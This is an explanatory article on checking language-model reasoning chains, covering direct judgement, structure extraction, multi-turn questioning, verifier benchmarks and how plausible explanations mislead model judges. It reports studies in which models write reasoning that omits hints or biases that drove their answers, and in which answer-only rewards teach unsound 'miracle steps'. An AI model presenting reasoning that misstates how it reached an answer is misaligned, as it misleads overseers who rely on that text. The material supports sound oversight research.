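# Comparing Ways to Check a Language Model's Reasoning: Direct Judgement, Structure Extraction and Multi-Turn Questioning

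## What is checked, and three ways to check it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, one fragment at a time. It can answer a question at once, or it can write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers usually call these steps a "chain of thought", and *reasoning chain* means the same thing.

Developers encourage models to write chains of reasoning because this often raises accuracy on multi-step problems and because people can read the chains. A doctor given a suggested diagnosis and the reasons for it can judge whether the reasons are good. Many problems have no answer key, so the written reasons are most of what a reader can use to judge the answer.

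A *verifier* is the model or person that decides whether to accept a chain. Some methods add a *respondent*, a model that answers the verifier's questions about the chain. The respondent may be the model that wrote the chain or a different one. A chain is *sound* if every step it needs holds, and *flawed* otherwise. Neither definition depends on whether the final answer is right.

Whether a chain is flawed under this definition depends on which steps count as "needed". *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 chains that reached a right answer but contained an error. In eight, the error lay in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a supplementary claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not overturn the requested conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. Those two are flawed,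 and the first fifteen are not. A chain with a slip is flawed only if its argument used the wrong result, so between two and nine of the 24 chains are flawed. Anyone who labels chains for an experiment has to settle such cases in advance. Raters in the study's pilot disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

### Three questions about one chain

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simple problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought squares the short sides and adds the results to get 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

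An answer key can show whether 30 is right. Anyone who knows Pythagoras' theorem can go through the written argument line by line to see whether it holds. A third thing to check is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer. The model may have met the 5-12-13 triangle many times in its training text, retrieved 30 more or less directly, and still written the same derivation.

In a deductive problem like this one, a sound chain always ends in a right answer, so a wrong answer means the chain has a flaw. But a right answer doesn't show that the steps are sound. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduced REVEAL, a benchmark for testing verifiers, on this basis. The task is to decide whether a chain correctly justifies its answer, which it may not do even if the answer is correct.

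*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written chain reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues define it causally. The answer should depend on the written steps, and the text should disclose every factor that significantly influenced the answer, though it need not record every internal operation. Soundness, or whether the reasoning is correct, is separate, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. The literature has not always separated the two. In an earlier version of their paper, Barez and colleagues included procedural correctness in the definition of faithfulness. The 2026 text grants that a faithful chain may contain wrong reasoning, yet a paragraph later it still counts soundness among conditions that are "jointly necessary". It is safer to check the two separately because they call for different evidence.

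### What a verdict on the text cannot establish

A model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't match the process that produced its answer, even on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres on the first question and answered no. On the second, it left out the hemispheres, argued that "south of" has little meaning between continents, and again answered no. In 200 samples of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

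The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model already favoured on that type of question. By this test, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers also discuss the possibility that a change of wording may change which facts a model retrieves, which would look much the same to an observer. This cannot explain every case, because in a median of 18% of flagged pairs the cited facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

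Gemini's *first* chain is the most informative case for checking. Its argument is sound, since a place in India cannot lie south of one in Argentina, so a verifier would be correct to accept it. Only the reversed question gives reason to doubt that the hemispheres had much to do with Gemini's answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through a chain of reasoning. They also cut chains short and made the model answer immediately, and they had a second model read the partial text and report whether it had reached an answer yet. On multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text continued for some time as if the answer were still undecided. The researchers measured this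 gap by comparing how fast the probe and the reader gain accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the gap fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.435 to 0.227 for GPT-OSS 120B. The written steps therefore seem to contribute more to the answer when the problem is hard, though how much more depends on the model.

A third line of evidence is more contested. Experimenters add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases in which it changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available models this way and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, depending on the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out differs from misreporting, since any short account of a large computation omits things.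 In some of their settings, hints appeared up to 90% of the time once the models were allowed to generate more text. The objection seems right about what hint tests measure, but it has less force against the reversed questions, where the evidence is an inconsistency between two answers rather than an unmentioned hint.

When a verifier correctly accepts a chain, it establishes only that the argument supports the answer. The model may have reached the answer another way or may argue differently about the next case, and a hint or habitual bias may have decided the answer in advance. Rejection has limits too. Barez and colleagues describe chains in which a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds 13 to the other sides without comment and gets the right perimeter. The text is flawed, but the model evidently computed the 13 in a step it didn't write down. Arcuschin and colleagues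 conclude that chains are more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

### One fraction, three checks

There are three broad ways to check a chain:

- In *direct judgement* the verifier reads the chain and gives a verdict, with no questions and no required intermediate structure.
- In *one-shot extraction* the verifier writes out the chain's premises, its steps and what depends on what, all in one pass, and a check of those items follows.
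- In *multi-turn questioning* the verifier puts questions to a respondent over several turns, each of which can depend on earlier answers, and gives its verdict at the end.

All three methods work mainly on the written argument. Direct judgement uses the text as it stands, structure extraction rearranges it, and multi-turn questioning produces more of it. Questioning can reveal inconsistencies like those Arcuschin and colleagues found, which are indirect evidence about how the model reached its answer, but any justification the model gives when questioned is also only text.

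A classic school arithmetic error shows how the three methods differ. A model has to simplify 16/64 and writes this chain of reasoning: "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cancel the sixes. What remains is 1/4." The answer is right, since 64 is four times 16, but cancelling the sixes makes no sense because the 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty.

**Direct judgement.** A verifier that reads the chain may well do the division itself, get 0.25, see that this matches the chain's answer, and accept. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the judge to mark flawed reasoning as flawed even when the final answer is correct, and to name the earliest bad step. With that prompt, a capable model has a good chance of catching the cancelled sixes. Still, a correct answer seems to make faulty reasoning harder to detect. In *Catching The Correct Answer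 Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors that assess students' explanations, the tutors detected faulty reasoning 93.5% of the time when the student's answer was wrong and 83% of the time when it was right.

**One-shot extraction.** Here the verifier has to write down what the chain relies on, including what the chain leaves unstated:

1. The fraction is 16/64. (Given.)
2. The digit 6 occurs in the numerator and in the denominator. (Stated, and true.)
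3. Striking out a digit that occurs in both leaves the value of the fraction unchanged. (Unstated, and false.)
4. So 16/64 equals 1/4. (From 1, 2 and 3.)

The chain never states line 3, but line 4 does not follow without it. Once the premise is written out, almost anyone who knows fractions will reject it. The check depends on the verifier transcribing that premise accurately. The false rule resembles a true one, that a common *factor* may be cancelled, and a charitable verifier might write down the true rule instead. That would still expose the error if 6 is still given as the common factor in the next line, since 6 divides neither number. But if the verifier supplies 16 as the factor, it has quietly repaired the chain and will accept an argument the model never made.

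In multi-turn questioning, the verifier asks the respondent to apply the same step to 12/24. Cancelling the twos gives 1/4, but 12/24 is 1/2. The verifier only needs to suspect the step and pick a case where a bad rule and a good one give different results; it doesn't need to have put the hidden premise into words first. Asking about 19/95 would not have exposed the error, because cancelling the nines gives 1/5, which is correct. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* similarly advises people who write test questions to check whether a known error gives the right answer for the chosen numbers, and to change the numbers if it does.

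The respondent may avoid the contradiction by replying that cancelling the sixes was only shorthand and that it really divided both numbers by 16. That is a good argument for 1/4, but it is a different argument, and the verifier has to keep track of which one it is judging. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a questioning procedure in which one model defends an answer through three to five small claims and a second model challenges the weakest of them, until it accepts, rejects or runs out of turns. The procedure assigns high confidence to an answer that the second model accepts and the first never revised. This is a sensible way to judge whether an answer is reliable, which is the paper's aim, but it would not by itself reveal the cancelled sixes, because the respondent can replace its whole argument without changing its answer of 1/4.

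### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. We can see both by comparing the first chain with a second one that simplifies 16/64 by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain: "cancel the sixes" | False acceptance | Correct |
| Sound chain: "divide both by 16" | Correct | False rejection |

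The *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed chains that the verifier accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound chains that it rejects. Suppose a verifier checks 20 flawed chains and 80 sound ones, and it accepts 5 of the flawed chains and rejects 8 of the sound ones. Its false acceptance rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 8/80, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is different from the share of accepted chains that are flawed, which is 5/77 here, or about 6.5%. That share would change with the mix of flawed and sound chains, even if the verifier stayed the same.

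Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. A verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. One that only compares the final answer with a key has a false rejection rate of zero on problems like these, but its false acceptance rate is 100% if every flawed chain in the set happens to end in the right answer. Sedoc and colleagues expect language models to make both kinds of error as verifiers, particularly near the limit of their knowledge of the subject. They use terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which "soundness" describes the checking procedure (it seldom accepts false claims) rather than the chain being checked.

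Accepting the first chain does little harm if all anyone wants is the value of 16/64, since 1/4 is the right answer. It still counts as an error because the same step usually gives the wrong answer for other fractions. There are 360 fractions below one, free of zeros, whose two-digit numerator ends in the first digit of their two-digit denominator. Cancelling the shared digit gives the correct value for exactly four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A person or program that learns the method from the accepted chain will get the other 356 wrong.

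A model rewarded only for its final answers can learn unsound methods, because a lucky step gets the same reward as a valid one. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained this way and found 131 instances of unsound reasoning among its correct answers. The most common type, with 34 instances, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. Another 22 were of a type they call "Numerical Coincidence", which they illustrate with cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. When they rewarded the whole solution instead of the answer, abrupt jumps to the correct result, one of the worst types, became 71% less common.

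Larger models make such errors too, though it is hard to say how often. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 problems and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. They had chosen these problems because the small model's right answers to them were all unsound, so the rates will be higher than on an ordinary set. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models read one model's solutions to a 2026 mathematics competition. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a right answer, of which 0.17 were fatal, compared with 2.31 fatal defects per solution with a wrong answer. The models on the panel also make mistakes, so some of the defects flagged in right-answer solutions may not be real.

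## Direct judgement: a verdict from one reading

Direct judgement can take as little as one call to a language model. The prompt contains the question, the reasoning chain and instructions on what counts as an error, and the model returns a verdict. Researchers often call a model in this role a "judge" or a "critic".

Some set-ups give the verifier extra information. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers on university-level science and engineering problems and supplies the correct final answer, though usually not the working. The REVEAL benchmark from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* includes Wikipedia paragraphs for checking each factual claim.

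The instructions set the standard for correctness, which differs between papers. Wang and colleagues tell the verifier to presume a derivation is correct unless it finds a fundamental error, such as a miscalculation or a false statement. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad proofs, counts a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake or invokes a result without enough justification. A proof that relies on a true but unproved claim would fail the second standard but might well pass the first.

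The reply can be a single accept or reject, a label for every step, or the number of the first wrong step. Some trained verifiers return a score for each step, and the user picks a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Many benchmarks require the first wrong step because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain that finds *x* = 2 when it should be 3 and then does correct algebra with the 2.

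A verifier can correctly reject a flawed chain but identify the wrong step as the error. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore reports two figures, one for how well a verifier distinguishes valid proofs from invalid ones and one that also requires it to locate the error correctly. Only the first relates directly to the false acceptance rate. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify combine a verifier's accuracy on flawed chains, *a*, and on sound chains, *b*, into an F1 score, defined as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A verifier that accepts every chain scores zero because *a* = 0, even though *b* = 1. When the task is to find the first error, *a* is the share of flawed chains in which the verifier identifies the right step.

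SocREval, a prompt design from 2023, uses ideas from the Socratic method in its instructions. Its judge reads a finished reasoning chain and rates it without asking any questions, so it is a form of direct judgement rather than multi-turn questioning.

### The whole chain or every prefix

A verifier can give one verdict on the whole chain, or it can judge each *prefix*, meaning the first step, then the first two, and so on to the end. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines the second procedure formally. For each prefix, the verifier answers yes if the last step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. It accepts the chain only if it answers yes for every prefix. Otherwise it reports the first step at which it answered no.

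In the chain that cancels the sixes in 16/64, the first prefix contains only the statement that there is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, and it passes. The second adds "Cancel the sixes" and should fail. If the verifier sees only the prefix, it has to judge that step before it has read the answer of 1/4, so the correct answer is less likely to lead it to accept the step. However, Balcan and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't certify progress, so a list of true statements that never reaches the answer could pass.

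In REVEAL, combining separate verdicts on the steps worked much better than asking for one verdict on the whole chain. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and flawed chains, rose from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM-2-L, a 2023 Google model, and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3. Nearly all the gain came from flawed chains, which made up 80% of the set, and a verifier can score well on those simply by rejecting more chains. A verifier that rejected every chain would score about 89 on the flawed class, higher than any of the step-by-step verifiers, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44. The step-by-step verifiers could therefore tell sound chains from flawed ones to some extent. They also used several model calls per chain instead of one, which alone could account for part of the improvement.

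Results for newer models are more mixed. Pandit and colleagues compared prompting a model for the first wrong step with prompting it to label every step, which also identifies the first error. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's F1 score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that the longer task makes a model examine each step more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps. They advise trying both prompts on each verifier.

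### How errors add up over ten steps

Judging every step gives the verifier more chances to catch an error, but also to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, misses 30% of bad ones, and makes these errors independently. A sound ten-step chain passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the verifier wrongly rejects about 40% of such chains. If one of the ten steps is bad, the chain passes only if the verifier misses that step and accepts the other nine. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.19.

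| Good steps wrongly rejected | Sound ten-step chains rejected | Chains with one bad step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 27.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 11.6% |

The last column improves as the verifier gets worse at recognising good steps, because it rejects more flawed chains for the wrong reason. If the fifth step is the bad one and the 5% rate applies, the verifier rejects the chain 81% of the time but flags the fifth step only 57% of the time. In the other 24%, it flags a step that has no error of its own. This is a good reason to record which step the verifier flags as well as its verdict.

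The result also depends on how the text is divided into steps. At a 2% false alarm rate, cutting the same argument into twenty steps instead of ten would raise the false rejection rate from 18% to 33%, unless shorter steps are easier to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that models break up their solutions very unevenly, so they had a language model re-divide all of them before labelling. Reading ten prefixes separately also means reading 55 steps' worth of text instead of ten.

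Errors on real chains seem to be less damaging than independence would imply. Solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps, and the averages Pandit and colleagues report for GPT-5 imply that it recognised at most 94% of good steps. If its errors were independent, about 58% of sound solutions of average length would pass, but it accepted at least 86% of sound solutions. Its false alarms must either cluster in a few solutions or fall mostly on good steps in flawed ones, though part of the gap may also arise because sound solutions are shorter than average. The table is therefore more useful for showing what can happen than for predicting what will.

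Balcan and colleagues study a learner that has a finite list of candidate rules for judging reasoning steps, one of which is correct. After each verdict, the learner sees where the first error actually was. It can place the first error too early, or it can falsely accept a faulty step by placing the first error too late or missing it altogether. With 1,024 candidate rules and both kinds of mistake allowed, the learner can keep its total to ten. If it must never be late, some lists of rules force it to make 1,023 mistakes, all of them too early. Allowing a single late verdict on those same lists cuts the total to one. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a verifier allowed no false acceptances can make far more mistakes than one allowed very few.

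### How people label the steps

To score a verifier, someone first has to decide where the errors are. Even experts find this difficult.

REVEAL's chains came from three language models answering general-knowledge questions. Five annotators judged the logic of each chain while taking its facts as given, and five separately compared its factual claims with Wikipedia. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for facts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers set aside the 18% of chains with unresolved labels, which left 1,002. Under a demanding rule, only 200 of those counted as fully correct. The researchers also checked 40 steps that Wikipedia did not support and found that 21 were true. Some of REVEAL's "incorrect" chains are therefore probably sound in the sense used here.

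ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, written by twelve openly available models. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, and acknowledge that this may have removed some of the hardest cases. The experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

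For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and collected 200 solutions from three strong models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators labelled all 1,860 steps and reviewers went over the labels three times, which took more than 500 hours in total. The models made the errors in these solutions themselves, whereas other benchmarks plant errors. In PRMBench, for example, a language model alters the steps and people check the result, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). This is cheaper, but planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

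Most work in the field is on mathematics. The two exceptions the survey lists are BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers logic puzzles, and MR-Ben, which covers seven subjects, including medicine and computer code.

### How well verifiers score

At the end of 2024, a prompted reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, already did well on ProcessBench, with an average F1 of 87.9 against 61.9 for GPT-4o. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 91.7% of sound ones. GPT-4o's rates were 45.2% and 65.6%.

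Those results didn't carry over to harder proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained verifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker models failed by marking almost every step as correct. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 verifiers, with an F1 of 69.7 for finding the first error and 89.5 for deciding whether a whole solution was sound. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

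Pandit and colleagues also looked at individual steps that Seed-OSS-36B had wrongly accepted. In one, the solution claimed that an identity held in general but proved it at only one point. In another, a proof by cases left out a case. To catch the error, a reader following either argument has to notice that something is missing, because neither example contains a miscalculation.

Flawed chains with right answers are the best test of whether a verifier has looked at the reasoning, but few benchmarks report results on them separately. PRIME does so for eight of its verifiers. CompassVerifier, a model trained mainly to compare answers, rejected 4.7% of these chains. The best of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected 45.9%, so it wrongly accepted about 54%. Its accuracy over the whole benchmark was about 82%, which doesn't show how often it accepts flawed reasoning when the answer is right.

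However, the 54% rate is a poor guide to ordinary chains. To obtain hard cases, Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed. This removed every flawed chain that the model rejected all eight times and every one it accepted all eight times. Comparison with the seven other verifiers is also difficult, because the selection depended only on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. PRIME does not report separate results of this kind for the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which were right on about 88% of the whole benchmark.

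A verifier with such weaknesses can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. When they rewarded a solution only if its answer was right and the judge approved its reasoning, the model averaged 47.1 over seven tests, compared with 43.2 when they rewarded right answers alone. However, one of the seven scores fell from 41.3 to 31.6.

### Longer thinking and repeated verdicts

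Verifiers are usually more accurate when they reason for longer before answering. In PRIME, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whole solutions correctly 77.0% of the time without extended thinking and 86.0% with it. Its accuracy on the final answer alone rose much less, from 88.1% to 91.8%, which makes sense if most of the extra reasoning goes into following the derivation. On Hard2Verify, increasing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high raised its F1 for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6.

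Another way to use computation is to sample several verdicts and take the majority. Voting favours the more common verdict, so it can correct occasional errors but will reinforce consistent ones. If a verifier misses a particular flaw 30% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts misses it 21.6% of the time. If it misses the flaw 60% of the time, the majority misses it 64.8% of the time.

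Pandit and colleagues combined 4 to 16 low-effort verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B by voting and found almost no improvement over using just one. One high-effort verdict scored 70.9, against 59.7 for one low-effort verdict. Their explanation is that checking steps is sequential work, so several hurried readings don't replace a careful one.

On ProcessBench, by contrast, voting over eight samples appears to have helped one model a great deal. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 71.5 with voting and 49.1 with a single verdict produced by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. Qwen2.5-72B gained less than three points from voting, and Qwen2.5-7B scored lower with it. QwQ's gain may have little to do with better judgement. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges without further training often returned no usable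 verdict, because they ran out of space or repeated themselves endlessly. Voting would hide such failures as long as some of the eight samples finished.

### Trained verifiers

Developers can also train a model, usually called a *process reward model*, specifically to judge steps. In a common design, they take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next fragment of text with one that outputs a score, and train it on chains with labelled steps. Such a verifier takes little compute to run because it doesn't generate text. Its quality depends heavily on where the labels came from.

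Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them instead. They cut a chain off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often the answer is right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight completions and, in one version, labelled a step correct if any of them reached the right answer. This measures whether a step can lead to a right answer, not whether the step is valid. If the 16/64 chain is cut off after "Cancel the sixes", nearly every completion will end in 1/4, so the method would label the bad step as correct.

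Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels by training the same kind of verifier on each and testing it on ProcessBench:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data. The completions and the model judge agreed about the error in about 40% of the examples, and training on only those examples worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels.

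Verifiers still depend on labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a new training method that beats an ordinary process reward model trained in the same set-up by 9.2% on ProcessBench. But the Qwen team's older verifier, which was trained on far more step-level labels, was still the strongest in that comparison.

### When the verifier can solve the problem

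Direct judgement works best when the verifier could have solved the problem itself. Pandit and colleagues observe that their ranking of verifiers roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard mathematics. A model that knows how to solve the problem can compare the chain with that solution, much as the ProcessBench annotators could use reference solutions.

But a verifier that can solve the problem doesn't need to check the chain to get most verdicts right. *Process Reward Models That Think* describes judges that set about solving the problem from scratch when they were supposed to assess the solution in front of them. Consider an extreme case, a verifier that always finds the right answer, compares it with the chain's last line and reads nothing else. Its performance on ProcessBench follows from the counts that Zheng and colleagues give:

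| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Of these, with a right answer | False acceptance rate of the answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 207 | 7 | 3.4% |
| MATH | 594 | 94 | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 161 | 24.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 259 | 34.1% |
| All four | 2,221 | 521 | 23.5% |

This verifier would reject more than three quarters of the flawed solutions and accept every sound one without reading any of the reasoning. It would be nearly perfect on school problems. It does worse on harder problems because right answers to them more often come with faulty working. On Omni-MATH, 51.8% of the solutions with a right answer contain an error.

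Asking for the first wrong step makes this shortcut much less useful, since a final answer doesn't show where a chain went wrong. A verifier could still use a subtler version, writing its own solution and reporting the first place where the chain departs from it. This would often find the right step, but it would also penalise sound arguments that take an unusual route.

Trained verifiers show a related tendency. Developers often test them by having them pick the best of several candidate solutions and counting how often the pick has the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight candidates, the verifier trained on human labels came third of four, with 64.9% right, although it was the best at locating errors. The one trained on their 860,000 completion-labelled examples came first, with 65.9%. A majority vote among the eight answers beat all four verifiers, with 66.2%.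 The differences are small, but they suggest that picking right answers and finding bad steps are separate skills. The researchers also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer. They take this as a sign that the models had drifted towards judging the answer.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, which suggests that a model might be good at checking problems it can't solve. They had each of the three models that wrote the solutions in their study label the steps of its own work. For most problems, the share of steps a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a model that labels every step "correct" will match the share it wrote correctly without checking anything. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to doing this, labelling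 the overwhelming majority of steps "correct" whichever model had written them.

Proofs at the edge of current research are a harder test, because the verifier often has no answer to compare against and little knowledge of the subject. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines flawed proofs that present false mathematical claims in rigorous-looking form, so that style as well as missing knowledge can lead to a wrong verdict. Verifiers that judged each proof as a whole consistently missed these subtle errors. A step-by-step procedure that also traced the outside knowledge behind each step rejected all the invalid proofs among these examples. To limit false alarms, it checked every suspected error a second time before rejecting a proof. Tracing what each step relies on goes beyond direct judgement and towards extracting the argument's structure.

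## Why fluent but wrong reasoning is accepted

The false research proofs that fooled verifiers looked rigorous, but their look may not have been what fooled them. A verifier can accept a flawed chain for at least four reasons, and the chain that cancels the sixes in 16/64 could pass for any of them:

- The verifier responds to style. The chain is short, tidy and confident, and reads like a correct solution.
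- It infers good reasoning from a right answer. It knows that 16/64 is 1/4, so it pays little attention to the steps.
- It shares the author's false belief, and also thinks that striking out a common digit is allowed.
- It fills a gap without noticing. It takes "cancel the sixes" to mean "divide both numbers by 16" and judges that argument instead.

These causes can act together, but they need different remedies. For example, rewriting chains in plain language would not correct a false belief that the verifier shares. An experiment can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the verdict changes.

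### Varying soundness and fluency separately

Fluency and soundness often go together, because models that write well also tend to reason well. If a verifier accepts more of the fluent chains, it might be responding to the wording or to the better reasoning. A two-by-two design separates these effects. The experimenter takes a sound argument and a flawed version of it, and writes each in both fluent and clumsy prose. The clumsy versions can have awkward sentences and untidy notation, but they must make the same claims in the same order and at about the same length. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should then confirm that the rewriting didn't change the argument, since a model that polishes a flawed chain may also repair it.

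The figures in this table are invented:

| | Clumsy prose | Fluent prose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains accepted | 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| Sound chains accepted | 85% | 95% | +10 points |

The two flawed cells contain the same arguments, but fluent prose raises the false acceptance rate by 20 points. In the sound cells, fluent prose also lowers the false rejection rate, from 15% to 5%.

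The gap between sound and flawed chains shrinks from 60 points to 50, which might suggest that fluency makes the verifier worse at telling them apart. But acceptance of sound chains has little room to rise above 85%. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, allows for this. Let *h* be the share of sound chains that the verifier accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate. Then

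*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well the verifier tells sound chains from flawed ones, and *c* measures how reluctant it is to accept anything. In the invented data, *d′* is 1.71 for clumsy prose and 1.77 for fluent prose, which is almost no change. But *c* falls from −0.18 to −0.76. Fluency has made this verifier more lenient without making it less discriminating.

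### How much is due to style

By 2023, researchers knew that style could sway model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the early findings, which include preferences for longer answers, for answers from the judge's own family of models, and for eloquent answers over more accurate ones. Newer experiments suggest that an explanation's claims influence judges more than its polish does.

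*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. The study kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without an explanation. As in the invented table, *c* fell (by about 0.4) while *d′* showed no clear change. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed the effect.

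Polished writing seems to explain little of this. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques lowered rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than plain justifications did, and the more rhetorical techniques had no larger effect. Generic explanation-like text made the judges slightly stricter. Apparently an explanation misleads only if it supports the particular answer. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw a plausible explanation. The experiment did not vary the wording of a fixed argument, so it can't isolate the effect of style as fully as the two-by-two design would.

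Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, came closer to varying fluency alone. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, into chains that answered factual questions. Putting the sentences at the start reduced the share of answers GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share Qwen3-8B accepted from 91.0% to 61.0%. Putting them at the end had a much smaller effect on both. Making all four sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly. These results show that judges respond to disrupted text, though irrelevant sentences may also give them a good reason to doubt the model that wrote the chain.

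Rewriting a poorly written solution doesn't necessarily make a model judge grade it correctly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a model judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic the same. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points. The set contained only severe grading errors, so this result doesn't measure how often style determines the grade in ordinary cases.

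### When the answer is right

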